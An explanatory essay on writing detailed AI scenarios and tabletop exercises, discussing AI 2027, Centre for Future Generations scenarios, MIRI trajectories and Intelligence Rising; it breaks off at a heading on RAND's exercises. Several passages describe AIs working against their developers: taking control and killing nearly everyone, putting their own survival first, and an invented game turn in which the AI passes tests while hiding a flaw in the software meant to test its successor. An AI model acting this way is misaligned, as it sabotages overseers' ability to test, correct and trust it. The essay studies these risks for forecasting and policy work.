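# Using detailed scenarios to test claims about the future of AI

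## What is a detailed AI scenario, and what kinds of claim can it test?

A detailed AI scenario is a written, step-by-step account of one possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) has large effects. It specifies actors, causes and usually dates. Some scenarios set out what their authors expect, while others explain a plan or help an organisation prepare for several possible futures. A scenario can also test a general claim about AI, because such claims usually leave out the steps between the present and the outcome, and a scenario has to include them.

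The claim that displaced workers will find new jobs, for example, rests mostly on history. Earlier automation created new kinds of work, and people moved into them. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes long AI scenarios, examined the claim in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* by supposing that general, human-level AI automates all knowledge work and asking what happens next.

In a month-by-month version, an accounting firm might replace its staff with AI in January. In March, one of the accountants starts a two-year course to become an electrician. The AI that does the accounts can also do engineering research, and thousands of copies of it are working on robotics. If robots that can wire a house go on sale ten years later, the accountant will have had a second career. If they go on sale in month twenty, they will already be doing electrical work when the accountant finishes the course.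 Someone can claim that "displaced workers will find new jobs" without choosing between those dates.

The AI Futures Project also asks whether manual work, and work that customers want done by a human, can absorb everyone who leaves office work, and what the companies renting out AI labour have an incentive to do. The group concludes that re-skilling is a bad response to this kind of AI, since the AI can also do the jobs people would retrain for. That conclusion requires robotics to come quickly and demand for specifically human work to stay small, and a one-paragraph example, which the group itself calls oversimplified, cannot establish either. But the example does turn a reassuring claim into a set of questions about dates and quantities.

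Pessimistic claims need to be tested in the same way. In early 2026 Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028, in which mass displacement of white-collar workers has pushed American unemployment to 10.2%, cut the S&P 500 share index by 38% and trapped the economy in a deflationary spiral. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Citadel Securities responded with a strategy report based on real-time economic data. Because the memo gave dates and figures, such data could help show whether displacement was on the memo's schedule. But data from 2026 can hardly settle whether displacement on that scale would drag the economy down.

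In the accountant's story, the arrival of the robots is a *branch point*, a moment at which events could plausibly go another way. The assumption that robotics comes quickly is *load-bearing*, meaning that the conclusion changes if the assumption is false. The month of the layoffs and the choice of accountancy are not load-bearing. The AI Futures Project concedes that readers cannot tell from a scenario alone which details are load-bearing, and that debates may therefore get stuck on minor ones. One remedy is to change a detail, work through the later steps again and see whether the conclusion changes.

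Speed matters a lot in this example, and AI scenarios have terms for discussing it. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence. It could be short because AI that does AI research can help to build its own successor, which then does the research better. In an extreme case defined by the Centre for Future Generations, which has written its own AI scenarios, a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for retraining schemes, legislation and treaties, but a one-month takeoff would leave time for almost none of them. Two authors who agree on everything except speed may therefore write very different stories.

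### Forecasts and kinds of scenario

A *forecast* is a statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a way to check it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. Such a figure is a forecast even if the forecaster has no particular sequence of events in mind.

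A *predictive scenario* is a story that its authors offer as their best guess. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes the arrival of superhuman AI in dated steps and states predictive accuracy as its goal. A *prescriptive scenario* shows a recommended plan in operation. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the group recommends but does not predict.

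A *counterexample scenario* is meant only to show that a general claim is false. For example, Vermeer's team at RAND started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to describe one.

*Scenario planning* means judging decisions against several different futures instead of one expected future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slackens, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030 (a lower threshold than superintelligence as defined above). The office doesn't estimate how likely each is. It also leaves out any action by the British government, so that a department can test its own policy in each scenario. The AI Futures Project uses *scenario scrutiny* to test a single proposal.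 Someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal succeeds, and notes where this is difficult.

The types call for different standards of criticism. A predictive scenario fails at its aim if events contradict it, but governments ignoring the plan in *AI 2040* would not by itself show that the plan is bad. A counterexample can refute a claim even if it is very unlikely. In practice the types mix. *AI 2040* also forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan, and a reader can reject that date while accepting the recommendation.

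### Where the method comes from

*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the method to military planning at RAND in the late 1950s, where analysts had to plan for a war between nuclear powers without any past case to study. In 1957, the RAND strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation and which mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty". Real uncertainty comes from differing assumptions and objectives, such as the relative value people place on civilian and military lives, and Kahn and Mann held that no calculation could remove it. Kahn came to use scenarios to deal with it. He wanted each scenario to answer the question "Precisely how might some hypothetical situation come about, step by step?" and to set out what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or help the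 process.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and helped found the Hudson Institute, a think tank that took scenarios to government agencies and corporations. In *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), adapted from a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener, he made most of the arguments that people now make for AI scenarios. Writing a scenario forces an analyst to deal with details that abstract discussion lets him avoid. It also brings out "branching points" that depend on critical choices. And invented case histories can partly make up for a shortage of real ones, which is as much a problem for superintelligence as it was for nuclear war.

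Criticism came early too, some of it from inside RAND. DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, found that the main deficiency of scenarios in defence research was that their authors usually wrote them for a crisis or war the user had already chosen. Such a scenario may help people rehearse a response to the crisis, but it is poor evidence that the crisis would arise, because the author has picked each step to lead there.

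The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the method into business. The economist Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Shell's French company knew of Kahn's approach, and in 1971 Shell decided to try scenario planning because its managers had come to distrust forecasts that assumed the future would resemble the present. According to Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, the first sets were disappointing. They combined obvious uncertainties into alternatives that managers could not use. The planners made progress when they studied the interests of each oil producer. They calculated that Iran would find more oil than it pumped for about five years, after which its reserves would shrink, giving it reason to switch from raising output to raising prices. By working out what one producer would do next, they tested the common assumption that supply would keep growing with demand.

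The *Harvard Business Review*, introducing Wack's article, credited Shell's planners with preparing management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. The story did much to make scenarios respectable. But Fosbrook argues that business publishers had an interest in promoting the technique and that its direct connection to Shell's strategy or profits was questionable.

The first dated future histories of AI in this style appeared around 2021. In June of that year Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, announced a *Vignettes workshop* (2021) where participants would write plausible futures and challenge the weak spots in one another's stories with questions such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" His own story, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), went year by year from 2022. Kokotajlo thought that earlier stories of AI catastrophe by the researcher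 Paul Christiano had helped people, but they gave no dates and hardly any numbers. He also observed that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, which is close to DeWeerd's complaint, and he tried to avoid this by finishing each year before starting the next. AI Impacts, the research group behind the workshop, wrote in *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) that the purpose was to check that abstract views about AI, including extinction stories and proposed safe outcomes, have plausible concrete instances.

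### What one scenario can show

How much a scenario proves depends on the logical form of the claim. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Form of claim | Example | What a scenario can show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X cannot happen" | AI could never cause human extinction | One sound case refutes the claim | How likely X is |
| "X could happen" | AI could take over most office work by 2030 | A plausible path supports the claim | Whether events will take that path |
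| "If X, then Y" | If AI takes over office work, displaced workers will find new jobs | Following the steps exposes weak links; a sound case of X without Y refutes the claim | How often Y would follow X |
| "X is 70% likely" | Superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 | One story can clarify what X means but cannot settle the figure | The probability |

The refutation in the first row requires a sound scenario, and because nobody has observed the events in a scenario, its soundness depends on the case for each step. Vermeer's team judged that even launching every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors, but that engineered pathogens or very potent greenhouse gases might not. The team concluded that extinction through AI would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible. If the team had found no route to extinction, that would have given the hypothesis some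 support but not proved it, because three researchers could have missed one.

Saying that an event "could" happen may mean only that the laws of nature permit it. The stronger sense, which is the one that matters to a government, is that people and institutions might actually behave as the scenario requires. Kahn held that, to seem plausible, a scenario must start from a reasonable version of the present and its decision-makers must act as analysts believe such people would. A path to disaster in which every government does nothing for three years is physically possible but hardly plausible.

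Detailed scenarios are most often used to test conditional claims. Most policy arguments rest on such claims, for example that the danger will fall if governments adopt a certain measure. Some consequences are nearly certain once the condition is met. In Wack's example, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can say on which day the flood will reach each city downstream. AI scenarios rarely have links that firm. In two of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030, but the effects on work differ. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear, while in "Transformation Economy", AI pushes people out of most tasks and displacement is widespread. If both are plausible, the level of AI ability does not by itself determine what happens to displaced workers, and optimists and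 pessimists both need to explain what else does.

A single story can't establish how probable an outcome is, because that depends on all the other possible futures as well. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain features, such as the speed of progress and the region that leads it, whose possible values combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. Many of those make no sense, but a story still describes only one and doesn't show how likely the others are. Even the most likely story may be unlikely, just as a year can be the most likely one for an event with a chance of, say, 15%. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for human-level general AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. Convergence Analysis uses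 scenarios to support forecasting by finding out which questions are worth forecasting.

A scenario can also be *plausible* without being *probable*. It is plausible if an informed reader can accept that each step might well happen, and probable if the reader should expect the whole of it. *AI 2027* has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending that start from roughly the same premises. Both may be plausible, but at most one can happen, and every added detail can only lower the chance that a story comes true as written. Implausible scenarios can also be possible. Kahn observed that many real sequences of events seem plausible only after they have occurred, and that "a man who knew no history might not believe any." He therefore advised analysts to seek plausibility without confining themselves to it.

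## How are detailed AI scenarios written?

People who write AI scenarios mostly follow one of two procedures. In the *sequential* procedure, a writer finds out where the story goes by writing one period at a time, taking each as given before starting the next, and revises the story after criticism. In the *parameter-based* procedure, writers survey the possible stories before writing any. They choose a few key uncertainties, list the values each could take, remove the combinations that make no sense, and write up some of the rest.

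### Writing forward from the present

The AI Impacts vignettes project used the sequential procedure in its simplest form. Writers revised their short future histories after each round of criticism until the objections subsided. When Kokotajlo announced the project's two-day online workshop of June 2021, he did not require literary skill or realistic views about the future, because the aim was to write something and then improve it. Anyone could also attend just to criticise.

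A story that survives this criticism has answered the objections its critics could think of, but critics who share the writer's assumptions also raise fewer objections. AI Impacts hoped that a large collection of vignettes would reduce bias in thinking about the future, though it had no systematic method for choosing which futures people wrote about. Participants also understood the task differently. Kokotajlo told Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that some people wrote dated timelines, as he did, while others described a day in a character's life in 2035. Such a description can be vivid, but it leaves out how the world got there, which a critic would want to check.

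Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for the workshop, then worked on it half time for about two months, by his own rough guess. Once he took a year's events as given, he asked only what would follow from them. In his story, companies sell popular chatbots, so users start asking the chatbots what they feel and think. Some answers offend people, and the companies train the chatbots to give consistent ones. Users find bland denials boring, so the chatbots end up with a developed and rather political account of their own situation. Kokotajlo told Sun that he would not have thought about any of this without going year by year.

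Kokotajlo based the outline of *What 2026 looks like* on trends. For the cost of training AI, he adjusted a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that by 2025 computing power for training would cost a tenth of its 2020 price, and that better methods would cut the amount needed to a tenth. Together, these changes would reduce the cost of training a model from a billion dollars in 2020 to ten million. He had no similar calculations for politics and culture. At several points in the scenario, he judged a development implausible but kept it because he could not think of anything more plausible. He also included corrections in the text, for example after Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media.

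He stopped at 2026, planning to use readers' comments to write the rest. AI takes over in his unfinished draft of 2027, a part he found difficult and confusing to write. He later worried that readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the story roughly right without noticing where he thought it was heading. A drawback of publishing a sequential scenario in instalments is that critics can object to each year as it appears but not to the conclusion until it is published.

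### How the authors of *AI 2027* worked

The sequel to the 2021 story took four years. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after that story, which limited what he could say in public, and after leaving in 2024 he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. Co-author Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

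Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the story and did it again. On a second pass, authors can make early events fit later ones, but they also know where the story went the first time. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, though an outsider can't easily check this.

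When the draft reached 2027, the team paused to run tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AI systems. The team then used ideas from the exercises in the scenario. More than 100 people commented on a draft at the end of December 2024, including think-tank and congressional staff in Washington, whom Kokotajlo asked about politics because he had no good way of modelling it. The team also changed the scenario in response to real events. An early draft assumed that SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would succeed, but the bill failed and the published version has no meaningful regulation of AI.

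Five research supplements accompany the story, covering computing power, the date of superhuman coding, the speed of takeoff, the goals of the AIs, and security. The AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents them as support for the story's key forecasts. According to Lifland's account to Filan, whether the authors calculated the forecasts first and then wrote the story to illustrate them differs from one supplement to the next.

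The computing estimates went more or less directly into the story, where they set the size of the training runs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI chips the industry can make given bottlenecks in its supply chain, converts them into a common unit (the Nvidia H100 chip), and works out how the chips would be distributed and used. In the story, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, trains its Agent-1 model with 4 × 10^27 arithmetic operations, 200 times the figure that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for GPT-4.

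The authors wrote down several hypotheses about the AIs' goals and put the one they thought most likely into the story. In it, AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, so the authors thought an important part of the plot was probably wrong in its specifics.

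The supplements on timing came later and mostly explain judgements that the authors had already made. For each milestone in the takeoff, the authors estimate how long human researchers alone would need to reach it, then divide by how much AI speeds up their research. If humans would need ten years and AI makes research twenty times faster, the step takes six months. Lifland said that this work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but it did not set the year. When the writing began, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median (the year by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened). His median had moved later by the time of publication, but changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and 2027 was still the most likely single year.

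A forecast is much easier to change than a story. In May 2025 Lifland revised the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* after feedback, lowering the probability of superhuman coders by 2027, and at the end of that year the group replaced the model. The authors' current view is therefore in the forecasts, while the story reflects an older one.

Lifland also pointed out that a scenario written sequentially can contain too few surprises if each step is the most likely continuation. Suppose each month has an independent 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The most likely outcome in any month is that no such event happens, so the author would never include one, even though the chance of at least one within two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. The authors tried to correct for this, and Lifland thinks they probably did not go far enough. But any specific surprise they add is itself unlikely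 and easy for critics to attack.

Errors also accumulate, since each period takes all the earlier ones as given. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last period in *AI 2027* that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. By then in the scenario, an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Major governments start to consider extreme moves after that, and most of what made the scenario famous also happens later.

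### Why *AI 2027* has two endings

The story splits into two endings when a committee of officials and company leaders, faced with signs that the AIs are working against their developers, votes on whether to slow down. The authors first wrote the race ending, in which the company carries on and the AIs eventually gain control and kill almost everyone. They then added the slowdown ending to depict a more hopeful outcome, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

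For the slowdown ending, they more or less reversed the procedure, assuming success and looking for steps that could lead to it. Kokotajlo had said that most stories are written this way. Lifland told Filan that the exercise was useful because of where it failed. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. In the published ending a few months are enough, and Lifland agrees that this involves luck. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written by a commentator at MIRI, describes the slowdown ending as full of "wildly optimistic miracles" and the race ending as the only realistic path presented.

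The failed attempts are evidence that a late slowdown is hard to achieve, at least given those premises. When the vote takes place in the story, China is only a few months behind, which leaves little time for caution. A branch that began two years earlier could include better security or a treaty. In 2025, Kokotajlo told Sun that the team was working on two more branches that would split from the main story earlier.

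### A sequential scenario in a day

*AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year. In early 2024, while the project was at an early stage, Lifland helped to run a workshop that tested how much of the benefit of writing a scenario people could get in a few hours. Participants first wrote a scenario in five stages running from the present to superintelligence. Then, in groups of three, they reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios, and estimated what they would expect if a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage. The last session was for free discussion and further revision.

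Twenty-three people filled in the feedback form, and nearly all called the workshop a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, and the organisers suggested spending much more time on writing in a future workshop. Dean later helped run a student version, which had two hours of reading and discussion, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small groups. It left out the probability estimates, which the organisers considered an improvement.

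The finding counts slightly against the vignettes project, which relied on criticism to make stories realistic. But the form measured what participants thought they had gained, not whether the discussion improved their scenarios. Criticism could improve a scenario even if its writer learned more from drafting it. Lifland thought the workshop had mostly got people to do something they had already been meaning to do.

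### Combining uncertainties

If a group writes several sequential scenarios to cover different futures, all of them might follow the path its members already had in mind. *Morphological analysis* is meant to prevent this. The group lists every combination of values that a problem's uncertain features (the *parameters*) could take, then removes the combinations that contradict themselves.

The Centre for Future Generations used this method between August 2024 and April 2025. The team identified 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent as possible. It dropped some because they act through other parameters, such as a crisis over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips. It dropped others because they are effects. Job loss, for example, depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become, although a labour ministry would probably have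 kept it as a parameter.

Each remaining parameter became a yes-or-no question with a threshold. Automated AI research counts as achieved, for instance, if AI agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold. Nine such questions give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude, and gave four examples:

- An arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because AI would probably not become a national security priority without it.
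- No reliable way of giving advanced AI its developers' goals, combined with no automated AI research, because the problem matters less when AI is weaker.
- One developer a year ahead of all others, combined with a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, without large-scale misuse.

The centre excluded the last combination because it judged stories about misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It did not consider the combination unlikely, so readers can't treat the absence of a harmless version as evidence against it.

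Applying all four exclusions to the 512 combinations leaves 210. The team reduced these to about ten stories, mainly by grouping similar combinations and deciding which situations policymakers most needed to see. The grid makes authors consider combinations they would not have thought of, and it leaves a record of some of their reasons. Authors still have to choose the scenarios themselves, so another team could start from the same nine questions and publish a different set.

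After this the centre's authors worked much as Kokotajlo had. They drafted each scenario year by year and gave related scenarios the same opening, up to the event that separated them. They consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, but no one directly affiliated with the industry. The early drafts assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so the authors wrote both endings. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released competitive models, they added a version of takeoff in which many developers share the lead.

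*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. In Plateau, the leading company bets in 2027 on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the run disappoints, investment collapses, and people get used to cheap, modest AI tools. In the other, the run succeeds. A competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. *The future of AI* gives no probabilities for the scenarios or their endings.

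The centre mostly fitted its figures to stories it had already written, whereas Dean's estimates went into the story of *AI 2027*. For example, the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Takeoff. These figures help readers compare the scenarios, but they are not independent evidence for them.

Authors can also write a set of scenarios without a grid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, describes four trajectories that differ mainly in how governments respond to advanced AI. In Light-Touch, companies keep developing AI with little government interference. In US National Project, the American government races to build and control superintelligence. In Threat of Sabotage, rival states keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In Off Switch and Halt, countries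 work together to build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them.

Barnett and Scher took some of these trajectories from other people's proposals and do not describe any systematic search for combinations. The trajectories have no dates or characters. Barnett and Scher ask what each one would need in order to work, how one could turn into another, and how bad four kinds of risk would be in each. Threat of Sabotage, for example, largely requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. They found this demanding condition without writing a story. They rate Light-Touch high for both loss of control and misuse, and Off Switch and Halt low for both. The ratings are their own judgements, and Off Switch and Halt is the trajectory they favour. Their diagram of how one trajectory might lead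 to another assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step, so it can't show how often the world would avoid it.

### One example written both ways

An invented case shows how the two procedures differ. Suppose that in January a company has an AI system that finds weaknesses in software better than any human team. A rival company is six months behind and usually publishes its models for anyone to download. The government can delay a release but has never done so. The question is whether hospitals will suffer a wave of cyberattacks by the end of the year.

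A sequential author starts with the first three months. The company gives its system to security firms, which find thousands of weaknesses in hospital software. The author takes this as given and has the hospitals fix the weaknesses by June. A critic who has worked in a hospital asks who tests the fixes, because a software update can stop a scanner from working. The author revises the story so that the AI writes the fixes in days, but the makers of medical equipment take months to approve them. In July the rival publishes its model, and attackers start using it while many hospitals are still waiting. The attacks come in August, and the government delays the next release in September, when it is too late to help.

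By writing the story, the author discovered that the outcome depends on whether the fixes are approved before the rival's release. The equipment makers were not among the starting facts, and faster approval is now an obvious thing to work on. But the story follows only one path, in which the rival published on schedule and the government waited, so the author has learned nothing about what would happen if either acted differently.

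Authors who use a parameter-based method might ask three yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Does the government block the rival's release for the year? Does the rival's model become public? Do hospitals have the fixes in place by July? The answers can be combined in eight ways, and the authors remove the two in which the government blocks the release but the model becomes public.

| Government blocks release | Rival's model public | Fixes in place by July | Likely result |
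|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No wave of attacks |
| Yes | No | No | Hospitals vulnerable, but attackers lack the model |
| No | No | Yes | No wave of attacks |
| No | No | No | Hospitals safe only while the rival holds back |
| No | Yes | Yes | Attackers have the model but find few weaknesses |
| No | Yes | No | Wave of attacks |

The sequential story is the bottom row. The table shows that getting the fixes in place by July prevents the wave whatever the rival and the government do, which nobody could have learned from the story alone. It doesn't show that the chance of a wave is one in six, since the rows may not be equally likely. Deleting the two combinations may have been a mistake. If someone could steal the rival's model, it could become public even if its release were blocked, and the table would omit a real danger.

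The table omits the equipment makers. Whoever made the table could have listed the approval delay only if they knew about it. A yes-or-no question about July also puts a hospital that is a week late in the same category as one that is a year late.

### One deep scenario or several short ones

A deep scenario is most useful when people doubt whether one event would lead to the next. Detail brings out motives that a summary would omit. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have an interest in calling for safety regulation, even if they had opposed it before. He told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that writing out a possibility can also make it look less plausible, because some plot holes turn out to be unfixable.

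Other people can also reuse the research behind a deep scenario. The Centre for Future Generations took its usual upper limits on the size of training runs from the compute research for *AI 2027*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on the same research. This saves a great deal of effort, but an error in the *AI 2027* estimates could reappear in scenarios that look independent.

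Several short scenarios suit someone who has to make a decision without knowing which future will arrive. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that strategists working on existential risk from AI should also try scenario planning, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions in this field. Short scenarios are easier to add to or replace, and a reader who sees ten endings is less likely to mistake one of them for the expected future. However, short scenarios contain less detail. The Centre for Future Generations deliberately left out most day-to-day disruption and most effects on particular industries, which would include a problem like the approval delay.

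Short scenarios can also show where people disagree. At some of Kokotajlo's workshops, participants each had three hours to write a scenario. The organisers then taped the scenarios to a wall, ordered from the fastest future to the slowest. Two participants could compare theirs and find, for example, that the scenarios matched for three years, then identify the event where they diverged.

Kokotajlo suggests a way to get some of the depth with less work: accept *AI 2027* up to the point where one disagrees, then write a new continuation from there. David Abecassis, who gave early feedback on the scenario, wrote such a branch. A branch lets its author concentrate on a single disagreement, but it keeps everything before the split, including the computing estimates and the early arrival of superhuman coders, so someone who rejects those has to start again from the present.

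## What do role-playing exercises add to a written scenario?

Someone who writes a new branch of *AI 2027* still decides what every government, company and AI system in it will do. In a tabletop exercise, different people make those decisions and a facilitator works out the consequences, so the players and facilitator produce the scenario together.

Players oppose one another in some exercises, such as the AI Futures Project's exercise and Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities. In RAND's exercises, the players usually belong to one government and advise it on a crisis that the designers wrote beforehand.

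### How an exercise runs

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, after China has stolen the American company's superhuman coder. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a Luma listing for an event in Montreal, describes a version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. The roles in that version include the American government, China, the press, and the leading company's leadership and safety team.

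*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from allai.events, announces a session in which a facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Each turn lasts about thirty minutes and covers one to three months. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes early versions of the game of that name, in which each turn covered two years. Players could act publicly or in secret, and the facilitator resolved both kinds of action.

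The AI is the hardest role to play. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. The other roles included a President, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, because nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the values people want. He ended up playing an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity.

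The AI became more capable each round, at the pace of *AI 2027*, but Adler had to make its plans, and he concedes that they were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. A facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more often, but then the facilitator is deciding how dangerous superintelligence is in the exercise.

A debrief follows the last turn. In RAND's exercises, the facilitator asks players to reassess their first decisions in light of what happened later (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

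### One turn

In an invented turn covering May to July 2027, the facilitator announces that the American company's AI now does most of its research and that China is running the stolen copy. The players negotiate for twenty minutes and then hand in their moves.

The President publicly proposes talks with China but secretly orders a cyberattack on the data centre that holds the stolen copy. China's leader publicly accepts the talks but secretly moves the copy to a military site. The head of the company's safety team asks for two months to test the next model, and the chief executive allows two weeks. The AI's player, who has rolled the same values as Adler, has the AI behave well in the tests and hide a flaw in the software the company will use to test the AI's successor.

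The facilitator gives the cyberattack a one-in-three chance of reaching the copy at its new site, so it succeeds on a die roll of one or two. The roll is five, and the attack fails. The facilitator also judges that China would trace the attack, and by the start of the next turn the talks have collapsed. Only the AI's player knows about the flaw during the game. In the debrief, the President learns that China had meant to negotiate seriously, and the head of safety learns about the flaw, which two weeks of testing had missed.

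A lone author could have invented any of these moves, but would have known about the cyberattack while writing China's reply to the offer of talks. The players did not know one another's secrets. The turn also depended on a one-in-three chance, a figure the facilitator made up on the spot.

### What opposing players contribute

At the 2021 vignettes workshop, critics could suggest to a writer that the American government would act at a certain point in the scenario. In a role-playing exercise, the person playing the government can take that action. The AI Futures Project argues that its exercise therefore produces scenarios that are "roughly in equilibrium", meaning that no actor has passed up an obvious way to serve its own interests.

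Players also find moves that a writer might not look for. In one of the group's exercises, all the AIs had goals their developers did not intend, and refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. Stories of a fast takeoff usually assume that an AI able to improve itself will do so. The players, who had to look after the AIs' interests, saw a reason not to. Anyone can judge that reason on its merits, even though it comes from a single game.

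Still, players can follow an actor's incentives only if they know them. A congressional staffer may have a good idea of how a President would react to a stolen AI, but is probably guessing about the Chinese leadership. Real leaders also act out of pride or on a whim, as a reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected. And players won't lose an army or an election over their decisions, so they may be more tempted to make drastic moves than they would be in office.

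### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, with players who included journalists, congressional staff and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most runs ended with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments did little and the leading company ended up with the power. The AI followed human intentions in some runs but not others. Every run included cyberattacks, some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated into a world war. The group stresses that every run is different, and claims only that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants.

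About 25 exercises informed *AI 2027*, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. The AI Futures Project also lists tabletop exercises among the sources for *AI 2040*, which recommends a course it calls Plan A. Two games show what exercises can contribute to a plan of this kind. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, while everyone else behaved as usual. China could not persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, and the AIs won easily.

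One explanation is that only the United States has enough computing power and influence to bring about a pause. But the second game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have to run the game again with an earlier start, and again with a bolder player.

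### Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues published an analysis of Intelligence Rising in 2024 and a journal version in 2025. The analysis draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. A game typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China.

According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the games' developers found that companies generally race each other, emphasising safety to governments but often neglecting it internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, a concern the developers say has been growing. Misinformation, bias and other problems appear well before very powerful AI does. The games otherwise vary widely.

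Opposing players can bring out the gap between what companies tell governments and what they do internally, because it requires someone to keep a secret from someone else. The trend towards military action is harder to interpret. Players may have become more worried about AI over those four years, but the game changed too. CSER lists five versions, including a board game and an online role-play game, each for a different audience, so the 43 games can't be treated as repeats of one experiment. The analysis also relies on what facilitators noticed, and Avin, one of its authors, started the project.

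### RAND's crisis exercises

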